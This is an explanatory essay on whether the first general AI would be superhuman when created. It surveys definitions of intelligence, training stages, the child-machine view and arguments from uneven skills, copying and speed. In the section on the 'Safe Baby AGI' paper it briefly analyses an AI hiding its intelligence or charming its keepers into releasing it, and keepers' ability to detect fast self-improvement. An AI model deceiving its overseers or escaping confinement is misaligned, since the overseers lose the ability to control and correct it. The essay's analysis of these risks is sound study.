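# Would a General AI Be Superhuman When It Is Created?

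## What does it mean for a general AI to be capable when it is created?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means an AI system that can do, or can learn to do, the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can. A chess engine or a photo-sorting program does not qualify, because each handles only one kind of problem. Researchers have been trying to build a general system since the 1950s. A long-standing question is whether such a system would already outdo people at most things when it is first built, or would start as a novice that still has to learn, practise or go back to its designers for improvement. The answer affects how much warning people would have. If the system started below human level, its makers would have time to study it as it improved, but they would not have that time if it started far above every human expert.

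Human-level AI matches humans on some set of tasks. The term is vague unless the writer specifies which humans and which tasks, because matching an average adult at mental arithmetic is much easier than matching a research mathematician at proofs. A system is superhuman at a task if it is better than the best humans, as pocket calculators are at long multiplication. A system can easily be superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it "hard" when it would happen too fast for people to react.

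*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) divides current definitions of general AI into those that require a system to be able to learn to do tasks and those that require it to do them out of the box. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a "do" definition, under which general AI can perform pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. OpenAI's charter also uses a "do" definition, describing highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That wording answers part of the question by definition, because a system must outperform humans at most paid work to count as general AI. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer "learn" definitions, partly because one can measure how quickly a system picks up a new task, while checking that it can do everything requires an ever-growing list of tests.

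### Learning ability and competence

The engineer K. Eric Drexler drew this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a Future of Humanity Institute report, where he objected that the standard definitions conflate learning with competence. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence in a similar way. Both definitions describe fully developed competence. Yet people call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can do little, and they call an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. This person has stopped learning, but anyone who saw their brilliant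 solutions would still consider them intelligent.

Developers commonly release each version of an AI system as fixed software that works without learning anything new, a condition that is rare and unfortunate in people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, needs the rewards only during training. A person learns from one life, in sequence, and passes knowledge on by teaching, whereas developers can pool the experience of many copies of a system running in parallel, train on all of it, and send the result to every copy. Drexler distinguished competence from learning for safety reasons, because if high competence does not require continued learning, developers can keep a very capable system unchanged while they test it.

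François Chollet, then at Google, drew a similar line in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) while looking for a way to measure progress in AI. He argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge (which he calls "priors") or with training data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got its skill from the knowledge its engineers wrote into it. At the opposite extreme, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores an enormous number of situations with the right response to each, and meets any new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited samples, the table could master any video game, but almost nothing in it would carry over to another task. We can safely infer intelligence from skill in people, but not in machines, because nobody is born knowing chess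 and a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks new to both, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

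In his mathematics, Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from a "skill program", which the intelligent system produces. For example, the intelligent system could be a procedure that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program would be the trained network. During training, the intelligent system repeatedly receives a situation, generates a skill program, receives a score and feedback on the program's response, and updates itself. When training stops, the last skill program has to respond to new situations without the intelligent system. Chollet presents this as a way to measure how skilled a system is at one moment. He says it does not describe a child taking a school test, because real test-takers keep adapting as they work.

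*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 comparison of AGI definitions, objects that Chollet's definition is tied to the abstract puzzles of his ARC benchmark and so may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. This objection counts more against the test than against the distinction between learning ability and skill, because one can doubt that such puzzles capture learning ability and still accept that it differs from skill.

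Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, put the same split into symbols. Let S(t) be a system's total score at solving problems at time t. That is its competence. Its learning ability is S′(t), the rate at which the score is rising at that moment, and they reserve the word "intelligence" for the rate. They then describe four kinds of system:

- Conventional software has a flat curve. Its score is whatever its makers gave it, and S′(t) is zero.
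- Most machine learning algorithms climb towards a ceiling, so S′(t) is positive but shrinks towards zero.
- Many AGI projects, including their own, aim for a score that rises at a constant rate with no ceiling.
- In the runaway scenario behind talk of a "singularity", both the score and its rate of increase grow exponentially. They doubt that anybody can build this one.

Ranking these systems by learning ability does not show which is most competent at a given time. Suppose, for illustration, that a conventional program starts at 100 points of competence and stays there, while a learner starts at zero and gains 10 points a month. The conventional program, which cannot learn at all, is more competent for the first ten months, and the learner is more competent from then on.

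IQ tests measure problem-solving, but they also work tolerably as a guide to how fast people learn. Wang and his co-authors argue that this is because people differ little in S(0), the capability they start with. AI systems can differ enormously in S(0), so a high score is little evidence of how fast a system learns. But their paper defines intelligence as S′(t), the rate at which capability changes, so a trained network that no longer changes has no intelligence in this sense, however well it performs. The same would be true of Drexler's amnesiac expert. That seems a good reason to describe capability and learning rate separately and to avoid the word "intelligence" where possible.

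They also use "human-level" in an unusual way, to describe a system whose built-in learning machinery resembles that of the human mind, regardless of what the system knows. Such an AI could be ignorant of nearly everything on its first day. They hypothesize that the machinery cannot get much better than the human kind, but that the knowledge and skill it accumulates can go far beyond any person's.

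Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, consider how a learner's environment affects its potential. People usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become, and "potential ability" usually refers to how likely a subject is to attain an ability and how quickly. Training and environment can speed or spoil that development, so a machine's potential is always relative to some range of environments, and a claim about what a new AI "could learn" is incomplete without a description of the teaching it will get. The paper closes by discussing whether designers should make machines intelligent or potentially intelligent, which is close to the choice between building an AI that is already expert and one that can learn to be.

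The claim must also include a time limit. In a later chapter, *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability with the right education, ignoring speed. If so, the ability to learn without a time limit is worth very little, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory would have it too.

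### The stages of making a system

There are at least five moments that someone could reasonably call the creation of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose AI systems, and the network's competence differs at each of them.

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine its output for each input. Before training, developers set the weights at random. At this point the network's output is noise and it has no competence, though the network and its training procedure together may have a great deal of learning ability. A random network has much less built in than a newborn does. Infants come with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and Chollet calls the picture of the human mind as a randomly initialised network a fallacy.

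Pretraining is the first long phase of learning. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and training adjusts its weights slightly after each batch of predictions. By the end, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming conventions and much more. This competence can be difficult to use, because the model tends to continue a text and may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

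In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. This brings out some competence the model already gained in pretraining and adds some new skill.

When a model is released, its weights usually stay the same, but the developer adds instructions, a search engine, a place to run code, and perhaps a store of notes. Specialists call bringing out a system's existing competence in this way elicitation. The same weights can look weak in a bare test and very capable with good tools, so two people who measure "the new model" in the same week may honestly disagree about it.

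The system may improve further once it is in use. It can learn a task from examples it is given, or keep records to consult later, without any change to its weights. Some designs would also keep adjusting the weights during use, which is what continual learning usually means. More often, developers collect the system's experience, train on it and release a new version. It is then hard to say whether the old system has improved or a new one has been created, and the new version may start with what thousands of running copies learned before it.

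Game-playing systems show how much ability can differ between these moments. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, began with random moves and finished training stronger than any human player. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and then beat top human players in a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Chollet reports that once the public could play against it, people well below champion standard found reliable ways to win within days. Whether OpenAI Five was superhuman when it was created therefore depends on which moment counts as its creation. It played hopelessly with random weights and could beat champions at the end of training. After release, ordinary players who had studied it could beat it, though its play need not have got any worse.

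Developers also choose when to release a system. If a company waits until its system outperforms experts, any system it releases will be superhuman, but this will reflect the company's decision to wait more than the nature of general AI.

### Three candidate answers

Writers on the subject give three broad answers. In each, "default" means what to expect if nobody makes a special effort to bring about the opposite.

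Superhuman by default is the view that the first general AI would surpass people more or less at once. The shortest argument for it comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that it follows from the definitions. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail that standard because there are tasks no human could learn, so an AI limited to human abilities fails it too. He adds that a true AGI could achieve all three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes: thinking like a human but faster, working like a large group of humans, and doing what humans cannot do. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, which would settle the debate about takeoff speed in favour of a hard takeoff.

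An agent that can learn everything may not be able to do everything when it is created, because it may not have learned anything yet and the definition doesn't limit how long learning would take. Yampolskiy's standard is also far stricter than the usual one. He grants that an AGI restricted to human domains and human capacity would be human-level AI, and most people have this more modest machine in mind when they ask about the first general AI. Better arguments for the superhuman view are based on the speed, memory and copyability of computers and do not depend on the definition of AGI.

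According to the "immature by default" view, a general AI would begin with the ability to learn and little else, like the child machine that Alan Turing proposed to educate in 1950. Wang, Liu and Dougherty come close to this view when they describe a system whose learning machinery is mostly built in and whose beliefs and skills are mostly acquired. The view is very plausible if creation means the moment the learning machinery first runs, but much less plausible if it means release, since the AI's education may be over by then. The view also doesn't imply that the immaturity would last, because a sufficiently fast learner might outgrow it in an afternoon.

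The remaining view is that a general AI has no default level of capability when it is created, because that level depends on how it is built. Deep Blue had chess knowledge from its first run because its engineers had built it in. A network with random weights starts with no knowledge, while one that starts from a predecessor's weights inherits its predecessor's knowledge. This fits Chollet's spectrum, which runs from systems made entirely of built-in knowledge to systems shaped almost entirely by data, with the ability to generalise varying independently of both. This is the most cautious of the three answers, but it could turn out to be nearly uninformative. If every practical route to general AI uses the same kind of training on the same kind of data, the result will be the same each time, even though it depends on the method.

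## Why would a new general AI start out like a child?

Alan Turing proposed the child machine to save programming time and labour. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, and then asked how long it would take to program a computer to play it well. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate every day for fifty years would write slightly over a billion digits, if they discarded none of their work.

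Turing asked how an adult mind reaches its adult state and identified three components, which were the mind's initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Programmers who write an adult mind directly have to supply all three, but if they write only the initial state, the rest comes from education and other experience. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped the mechanism was small enough to program easily, and assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

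Turing didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

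The teaching would partly use rewards and punishments, as reinforcement learning does today. But each reward or punishment conveys little information. A pupil who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel, such as a symbolic language, through which the teacher could give instructions. He had taught one small child machine a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

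These are reasons to build a naive machine, which would be easier to build than an expert one, but they don't show that a general AI has to start out naive. Turing left open how much the designers should build in, from almost nothing to a complete system of logical inference.

### From ignorance to harmlessness

The stronger claim, that every practical general AI must start as a baby, comes from Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). They were answering people who wanted to slow or stop research until theorists could guarantee its safety. Their argument goes roughly like this:

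1. A general AI must cope with environments that its designers did not foresee.
2. Designers cannot write down in advance all the knowledge that this takes. Coding even a child's knowledge by hand borders on the impossible, so the system has to adapt.
3. Acquiring knowledge takes time, energy and hardware. Even a system with the right data cannot draw every conclusion from it, because there are infinitely many.
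4. When its makers first switch it on, the system will therefore have no experience, and only the knowledge and resources that they give it.
5. A system in that state cannot threaten humanity. It would first have to gain hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and its keepers could notice and intervene.
6. Its later behaviour will depend on upbringing as well as design, so its makers can raise it to be beneficial.

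The first four steps are about ignorance and the last two are about safety. The argument that the system would start out ignorant is good if its makers start from nothing. But it depends on hand-coding and personal experience being the only sources of knowledge, and a new system can also inherit its predecessor's weights. Bieger and his co-authors insist that learning takes time, but copying a file takes very little. "The knowledge that they give it" could therefore be enormous, in which case the system would not start out like a child.

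Critics of confinement often worry that a very intelligent AI could charm its keepers into releasing it, or hide how intelligent it is. Bieger and his co-authors reply that a baby-level system could do neither. That seems right if the system really is ignorant, because a system that knows nothing about people can hardly plan to deceive them.

This applies only while the system stays ignorant. The paper points out that once the system can both read and use the internet, it could acquire vast amounts of knowledge, if its hardware and software allow. It concludes that keepers who want to avoid a fast takeoff must prevent this. But a general AI that isn't allowed to read would be of little use, and Turing wanted his machine to have a language early because teaching without one is so slow. The makers would therefore probably end the harmless stage deliberately. What happens next depends on whether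 the system learns faster than they can test it.

Bieger and colleagues think that keepers would easily detect an AI radically improving itself or learning dangerous skills. They add that even the most extravagant predictions don't have an AI going from harmless to threatening in a single step. But several steps in one night would leave keepers little more time to react than one step would. Detection may also be harder than they suggest. Turing expected a teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Keepers could fairly easily notice a system acquiring more computers, but would find it much harder to notice what it had worked out from its lessons.

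Ignorance can also be dangerous. A toddler does little damage mainly because it is small and adults keep it away from machinery. A naive AI with access to a power station's controls might cause an accident because it didn't know what they did. Much of the safety in the baby scenario comes from limited access. Keepers can also limit a knowledgeable system's access, but with less confidence that the limits will hold.

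Bieger and his co-authors say that nobody can predict the longer-term behaviour of an adaptive system in a complex environment, even with its full source code. They use this to argue against mathematical guarantees of safety, but it is also a reason to be less confident in educating the system. Their answer is to build systems, watch them and correct them, which is reasonable as long as mistakes still do little harm. A naive stage would give developers some time to do this, but that is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

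### A fast learner who knows little

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said the term arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs, and so came to suggest a system that can do everything. By that standard a human being is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

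Sutskever imagines producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know very little when released, and would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error. Patel restated the idea as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

The 15-year-old has low competence, which Wang, Liu and Dougherty write as S(0), but its learning ability, S′(0), is higher than any person's. On the day of release, it would count as a general AI if the term is defined by what a system can learn, but not if it is defined by what a system can do.

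It is also very different from Bieger's baby. A 15-year-old lacks a profession, but can talk and read, and has had years to learn how people behave. The argument that a newborn is too ignorant to deceive anyone therefore does not apply to it.

Sutskever did not claim to have built such a system. He said the models of the time had nearly the opposite profile, because they knew far more than a teenager but generalised "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expected a second student, who does really well after only 100 hours, to have the better career. Sutskever believes some principle of machine learning explains why people learn so well, but he would not discuss his ideas about it, so outsiders cannot judge how close he is.

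Patel raised the possibility that the fast learner becomes as good as Sutskever at AI research and then improves its own learning algorithm. But he thought something similar could happen without self-improvement. Copies of one model could take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them all at the same time and combine what they had learned. The combined model could do every job, which no person can, and Patel argued that it would be functionally superintelligent.

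This does not require any copy to learn faster than a diligent person would. Suppose that a thousand copies each spend a year learning a different occupation. If the developer can merge the results, one system will have mastered a thousand occupations within a year. Patel made the same point later in the interview, when he said that a system merely as good as a human at learning would be extremely powerful if it could merge its instances.

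Sutskever did not dispute this. Asked whether broad deployment would set off an intelligence explosion, he predicted rapid economic growth but would not say how rapid. He said there would be strong pressure to deploy such efficient workers, but that the world is very big and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI incrementally, because people find it hard to imagine powerful systems they have not seen. But if copies can pool their learning, the system would become superhuman through that gradual release.

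### Projects that start from experience

Several companies are now trying to build learners of this kind. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in August 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" in his announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Oak Lab wants to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience.

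In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the founders said the obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. If a neural network adjusts itself after every new example, each adjustment damages what it already knows. Some developers avoid this by collecting examples from many users and training on them in one batch, but an agent that learns only from its own experience has no such batch. To solve this, Sutton proposes giving each weight in the network its own step size, which sets how far a new example can move it. The system would learn these step sizes so that most weights hardly move. The network would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with.

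Sutton and his collaborators published an algorithm for adding new units, called continual backprop, in *Nature*. Oak Lab hopes to combine it with learned step sizes in the next couple of years to make a much better continual learner. Its founders also want a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology. He expects performance on the new path to get worse before it gets better.

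Sutton and Javed disagree with Patel about what pooling would lead to. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent that no single system could learn everything, and they expect many minds that share a design but have different experiences. That may well be true, but Patel's argument only needs one system to learn the jobs people do, which is much less than everything.

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, proposes the purest version of this idea. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investors Huang and Lin, describes his company's planned "superlearner" as an agent that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills. It would not be pretrained or imitate people. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David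 Silver*. The superlearner would not have a teacher who could talk to it, as Turing's pupil would have had. But its designers would still be responsible for its education, because they would have built the world it learned in to teach it.

The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported its new hires in September but described no experimental results. The company confirmed the hires and declined to comment further. The best evidence for the approach is still Silver's earlier work, such as AlphaZero, which learned games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Sutton told Sequoia that the field has yet to produce a system that learns its own model of the world and then plans with it. Javed added "at least not with self-discovered abstractions". That qualification matters because MuZero, which Silver also helped create, plans with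 a learned model in board games and Atari games.

Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, has the most concrete results. In Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, his slides for a 2025 talk, he complains that language models "can know everything without learning anything". According to Amii's summary of the talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he also argued that AI researchers were too comfortable with turn-based simulations, in which nothing changes until the program acts.

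His team therefore built a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and works a real joystick. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) reports that it learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in sessions of five and a half hours each. The team repeated each game at least four times, for nearly 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The robot improved at every game, although in Pong it still lost more points than it won over the whole session. It learned the games in separate runs, so the experiment did not test whether skill at one game helps with the next. The robot is a working child machine for a very small world, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same method could produce a general one.

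### How far the comparison with infancy goes

Some of the reasons people take so long to grow up would not apply to a machine. A baby's body and brain have to grow, whereas a computer has its full memory and processing power from the start. Turing did not think it would matter much if a machine lacked legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

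A machine also would not be limited to the experience of one life, or have to start again as every child does. Sutton, a strong advocate of learning from experience, doubts that future robots would all learn from scratch. He thinks only the first would, and that makers would then copy the trained agent and let the copies continue learning from there. He says that babies are an inspiration for his work, not a constraint on it.

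Keen's robot shows that an AI can perform worse after being copied to a new body. Javed and colleagues let the agent learn for six hours, then moved what it had learned to a second, identical robot. It did worse on all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing, apparently because of tiny differences in timing. The researchers let it keep learning in the new body in two of the games, and it improved. A copied robot might therefore need a short period of adjustment, though a copied program that works only with text has no body to adjust to.

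Speed is a less certain advantage. Turing noted that the parts of a 1950 computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he expected inefficiencies elsewhere to offset some of this advantage. Fast hardware helps most when the lessons are inside the computer, as they are with text or a simulated game, and much less when the machine has to wait for events in the world. Keen's robot got its five and a half hours of practice in real time, as a child would, and a machine learning to run a farm would have to wait for the harvest.

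In other respects a machine could start behind a human baby. Infants are born with a good deal built in, so Turing's blank notebook describes them poorly. Sutskever thinks evolution has given people a large head start in vision and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, and he thinks this partly explains why teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours. He also describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and able to solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Emotions may give people a built-in sense of whether things are going well, and a machine would have to get this from its designers or its training.

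Evolution cannot have prepared people for mathematics or programming in the same way, because both are too recent. People still learn them very well, which Sutskever takes as a sign that humans have a better general method of learning. If he is right and somebody finds that method, the first machine to use it might be clumsier than a toddler at some things but learn algebra faster than any student. Turing assumed that teaching such a machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, but its makers would have to do most of that work only once.

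## Why would the first general AI already be superhuman?

Some writers think the first general AI would already outdo people when its makers finish it, for several separate reasons. General AI might exceed people by definition. Its skills might be so uneven that most are far above human level by the time the last one reaches it. Computers are also faster than people and much easier to copy. Finally, a system might pass through the human range so quickly during training that nobody sees it at that level.

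### Matching everyone at once

Yampolskiy's strict definition of a general agent, as one that can learn anything any other agent can, is of little use for understanding more modest machines. But Yampolskiy also makes an argument that doesn't depend on this definition and is similar to Patel's about merged copies. No person can have every human skill, but an AI could, at least in theory. If it performed surgery as well as the best surgeon, translated as well as the best translator, and matched the best person in every other occupation, it would surpass every individual human overall without beating any specialist in their own field.

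AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that no single brain can do every task as well as the best brain for that task. The whole population of human brains is therefore better proof that human-level intelligence is physically possible than the single brain people often cite. If each brain had room for only one career, a machine that could do any career would need to store far more than a brain does, and might cost more to build.

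Much of this argument depends on which humans the system matches. A system that only matches the median adult at every task will not outdo surgeons or mathematicians at their jobs. Even a system that matches the best person at every task is not superhuman at any individual task.

Part of the question does not depend on the definition, because some tasks draw on many fields at once. To design a hospital, people form a team of architects, nurses, engineers and accountants, who spend much of their time explaining things to each other. A single mind with all of their expertise might do better. The fair comparison is with the team, though, and Yampolskiy is cautious about comparisons with groups. He thinks that an AI combining all the machine skills of 2020 would have outperformed any person on average, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. The size of any advantage depends on how much people lose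 by dividing the work.

Yampolskiy's paper opens with a company inviting you to test its new human-level AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that most people would fail too. But any computer can multiply and store a number, so the makers would have had to add these failures on purpose. A real system would probably keep these abilities while it was still catching up with humans in other areas.

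### Waiting for the weakest skill

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the high peaks. If "general AI" means a system that can do everything people can, it arrives when the water covers the last peak, and by then computers are far better than people at the lowland skills.

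An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A system has three skills, scored so that human level is 100, and starts at 40, 100 and 300. If all three scores grow at the same percentage rate, the weakest reaches 100 when all of them have multiplied by 2.5. When the system first matches people at all three skills, its scores are therefore 100, 250 and 750.

Developers would probably put more effort into the weakest of the three skills. It stops the system from doing whole jobs, so they have a strong commercial reason to improve it first. The table shows the level of each skill when the weakest reaches human level, under different assumptions about how developers divide their effort.

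| | Weakest skill | Middle skill | Strongest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| All grow at the same rate | 100 | 250 | 750 |
| The weakest grows at twice the rate of the others | 100 | 158 | 474 |
| Only the weakest grows | 100 | 100 | 300 |

In the last row, the system is superhuman at only one skill, and it already was at the start. Repairing weaknesses first avoids extra growth in the other skills, but it does not remove an existing lead. How far developers can do this depends on why the weak skill is weak. If they had neglected it, they can improve it quickly. If nobody knows how to improve it, the other skills will keep growing while they look for a way, and the gap could end up wider than in the second row.

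The scores also look more meaningful than they are. Few skills have units that would let us say a system with a score of 750 is seven and a half times as good as a person. Some skills have a ceiling too. AI Impacts points out that people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that choosing lunch off a menu with superhuman skill would gain them little. A machine can do such things faster or more cheaply than a person, but not much better.

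Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar argument from human evolution in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). When our ancestors first became capable of deep general thought, they had no other extraordinary abilities. They could not write code as well as Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time, or play superhuman Go after hearing the rules and practising for a day. A machine might already have such abilities when it became general, because training on large amounts of data had produced them.

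Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the opposite compromise. If generality is very useful, designers will try to get it as early as possible, even if they have to give up other things, such as speed or low cost. The first general system might therefore be rather poor. Yudkowsky found it very plausible, though not certain, that the first general systems would be weaker than humans, but he objected to the further conclusion that they would stay weak for years.

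The whole argument also relies on a "do" definition of general AI. Under a "learn" definition, the system in the example might qualify on its first day, with scores of 40, 100 and 300, when it would be superhuman at one thing and well below human level at another.

### Is there a scale to be above?

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but we do not call squirrels superhuman. Kelly expects hundreds of kinds of artificial mind, many of them better than people in some respects but none better in all. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution. Machines can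 beat any person at running, lifting or cutting, but after 200 years no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

This is a good reason to distrust graphs that place mice, people and superintelligence on one rising line. It is a much weaker objection to the argument about uneven skills, which compares each skill separately with the human level. If a system is better than people at every skill on a list, it is better overall however the skills are weighted.

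Kelly therefore also needs to show that no system could get ahead on every item, and he relies on trade-offs to do this. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so he thinks a do-everything mind will always lose to specialised ones. That may be true, but a general AI only has to beat people. It could be worse at chess than a dedicated chess program and still beat every grandmaster, and it could run the chess program when it needed to. Trade-offs would matter more if improving one skill pushed another back below human level. Kelly offers no evidence that they are that severe, and he grants that he could be wrong and that someone may yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

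His objection does count against the idea of a human-level stage. If artificial minds are as unlike ours as he expects, a system may surpass people at different tasks at different times without ever being level with them in general.

### What a computer has on its first day

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) lists advantages a digital mind might have over a human one. Its hardware could be faster and more parallel. It could copy itself, cooperate perfectly with its copies and transfer skills to them. It could improve its own algorithms or design new mental modules. It might also lack some human handicaps, such as faulty rules of thumb and thinking distorted by social motives.

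The first general AI would start with only some of these advantages. A program can be fast and easy to copy from the moment it first runs, but it would have to do some work before benefiting from redesigning itself. Whether it lacks human biases depends on its training, since a system that learned from human writing may have picked them up. Sotala also found that how quickly a digital mind could exploit its advantages depended heavily on how hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify.

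The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten such advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the excerpt reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he notes that minor differences in brain size and wiring between people and other apes have had enormous results, and that machine intelligence will allow far greater changes. AI Impacts also quotes his hardware figures from a summary by Joseph Carlsmith. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can tick two billion times a second, about ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerves at hundreds of metres a second, and light travels about a million times faster. Unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

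These figures do not mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person, because a processor tick and the firing of a nerve cell are different amounts of work, and billions of nerve cells work at once. A language model may need trillions of operations to produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word. If it writes ten tokens a second, at about three-quarters of a word each, it produces 450 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as people talk.

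Copying looks like a much larger advantage. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it once, so a developer who has just finished training has enough hardware to run many copies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, and that the model needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token and produces 10 tokens a second.

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second during training.
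- One copy needs 2 × 10¹² × 10 = 2 × 10¹³ operations a second.
- Dividing the hardware's rate by the needs of one copy gives about 2.9 million copies.

The copies need no sleep, so each could work all 168 hours of the week, about as many as four people with 40-hour weeks. Together, the copies could work about as many hours as 12 million people.

This calculation assumes that the developer stops training and uses every machine to run copies of the model, and that the machines run the model as efficiently as they trained it. In practice they are usually less efficient, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, there would be about 290,000 copies. A larger model would also need more operations per token, as would working with long documents. But even after a tenfold reduction, the developer would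 have a workforce the size of a city's within days.

Whether that workforce is superhuman depends on the job. If the job splits into many independent parts, such as checking a million contracts, the copies could finish it sooner than any group of people a company could hire. If it needs one very good idea, more copies help only if one of them might have the idea and somebody can recognise it. If each copy independently had a one in a thousand chance of finding a certain proof, 5,000 copies would have more than a 99 percent chance of finding it, and a computer could check the result. But copies of one system tend to fail in the same way, so their attempts are not fully independent. If the proof is beyond the system, even three million copies will not find it.

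Speed also helps less when a machine has to wait for events in the world, as it would while learning to farm. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. But he accepts that AI could speed up science a lot.

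A more basic difficulty is that developers could use speed and copying before their systems were as good as people. A system that understands less than a person might still do a person's job by working faster, remembering more and making many attempts. If so, by the time it matched people overall, these advantages would already be making up for its weaknesses, and adding them again would count them twice.

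### Through the human range in one training run

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the human stage could be so short that it hardly matters. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues for a "foom" scenario, a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. He does not think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, probably in 5 to 25 years.

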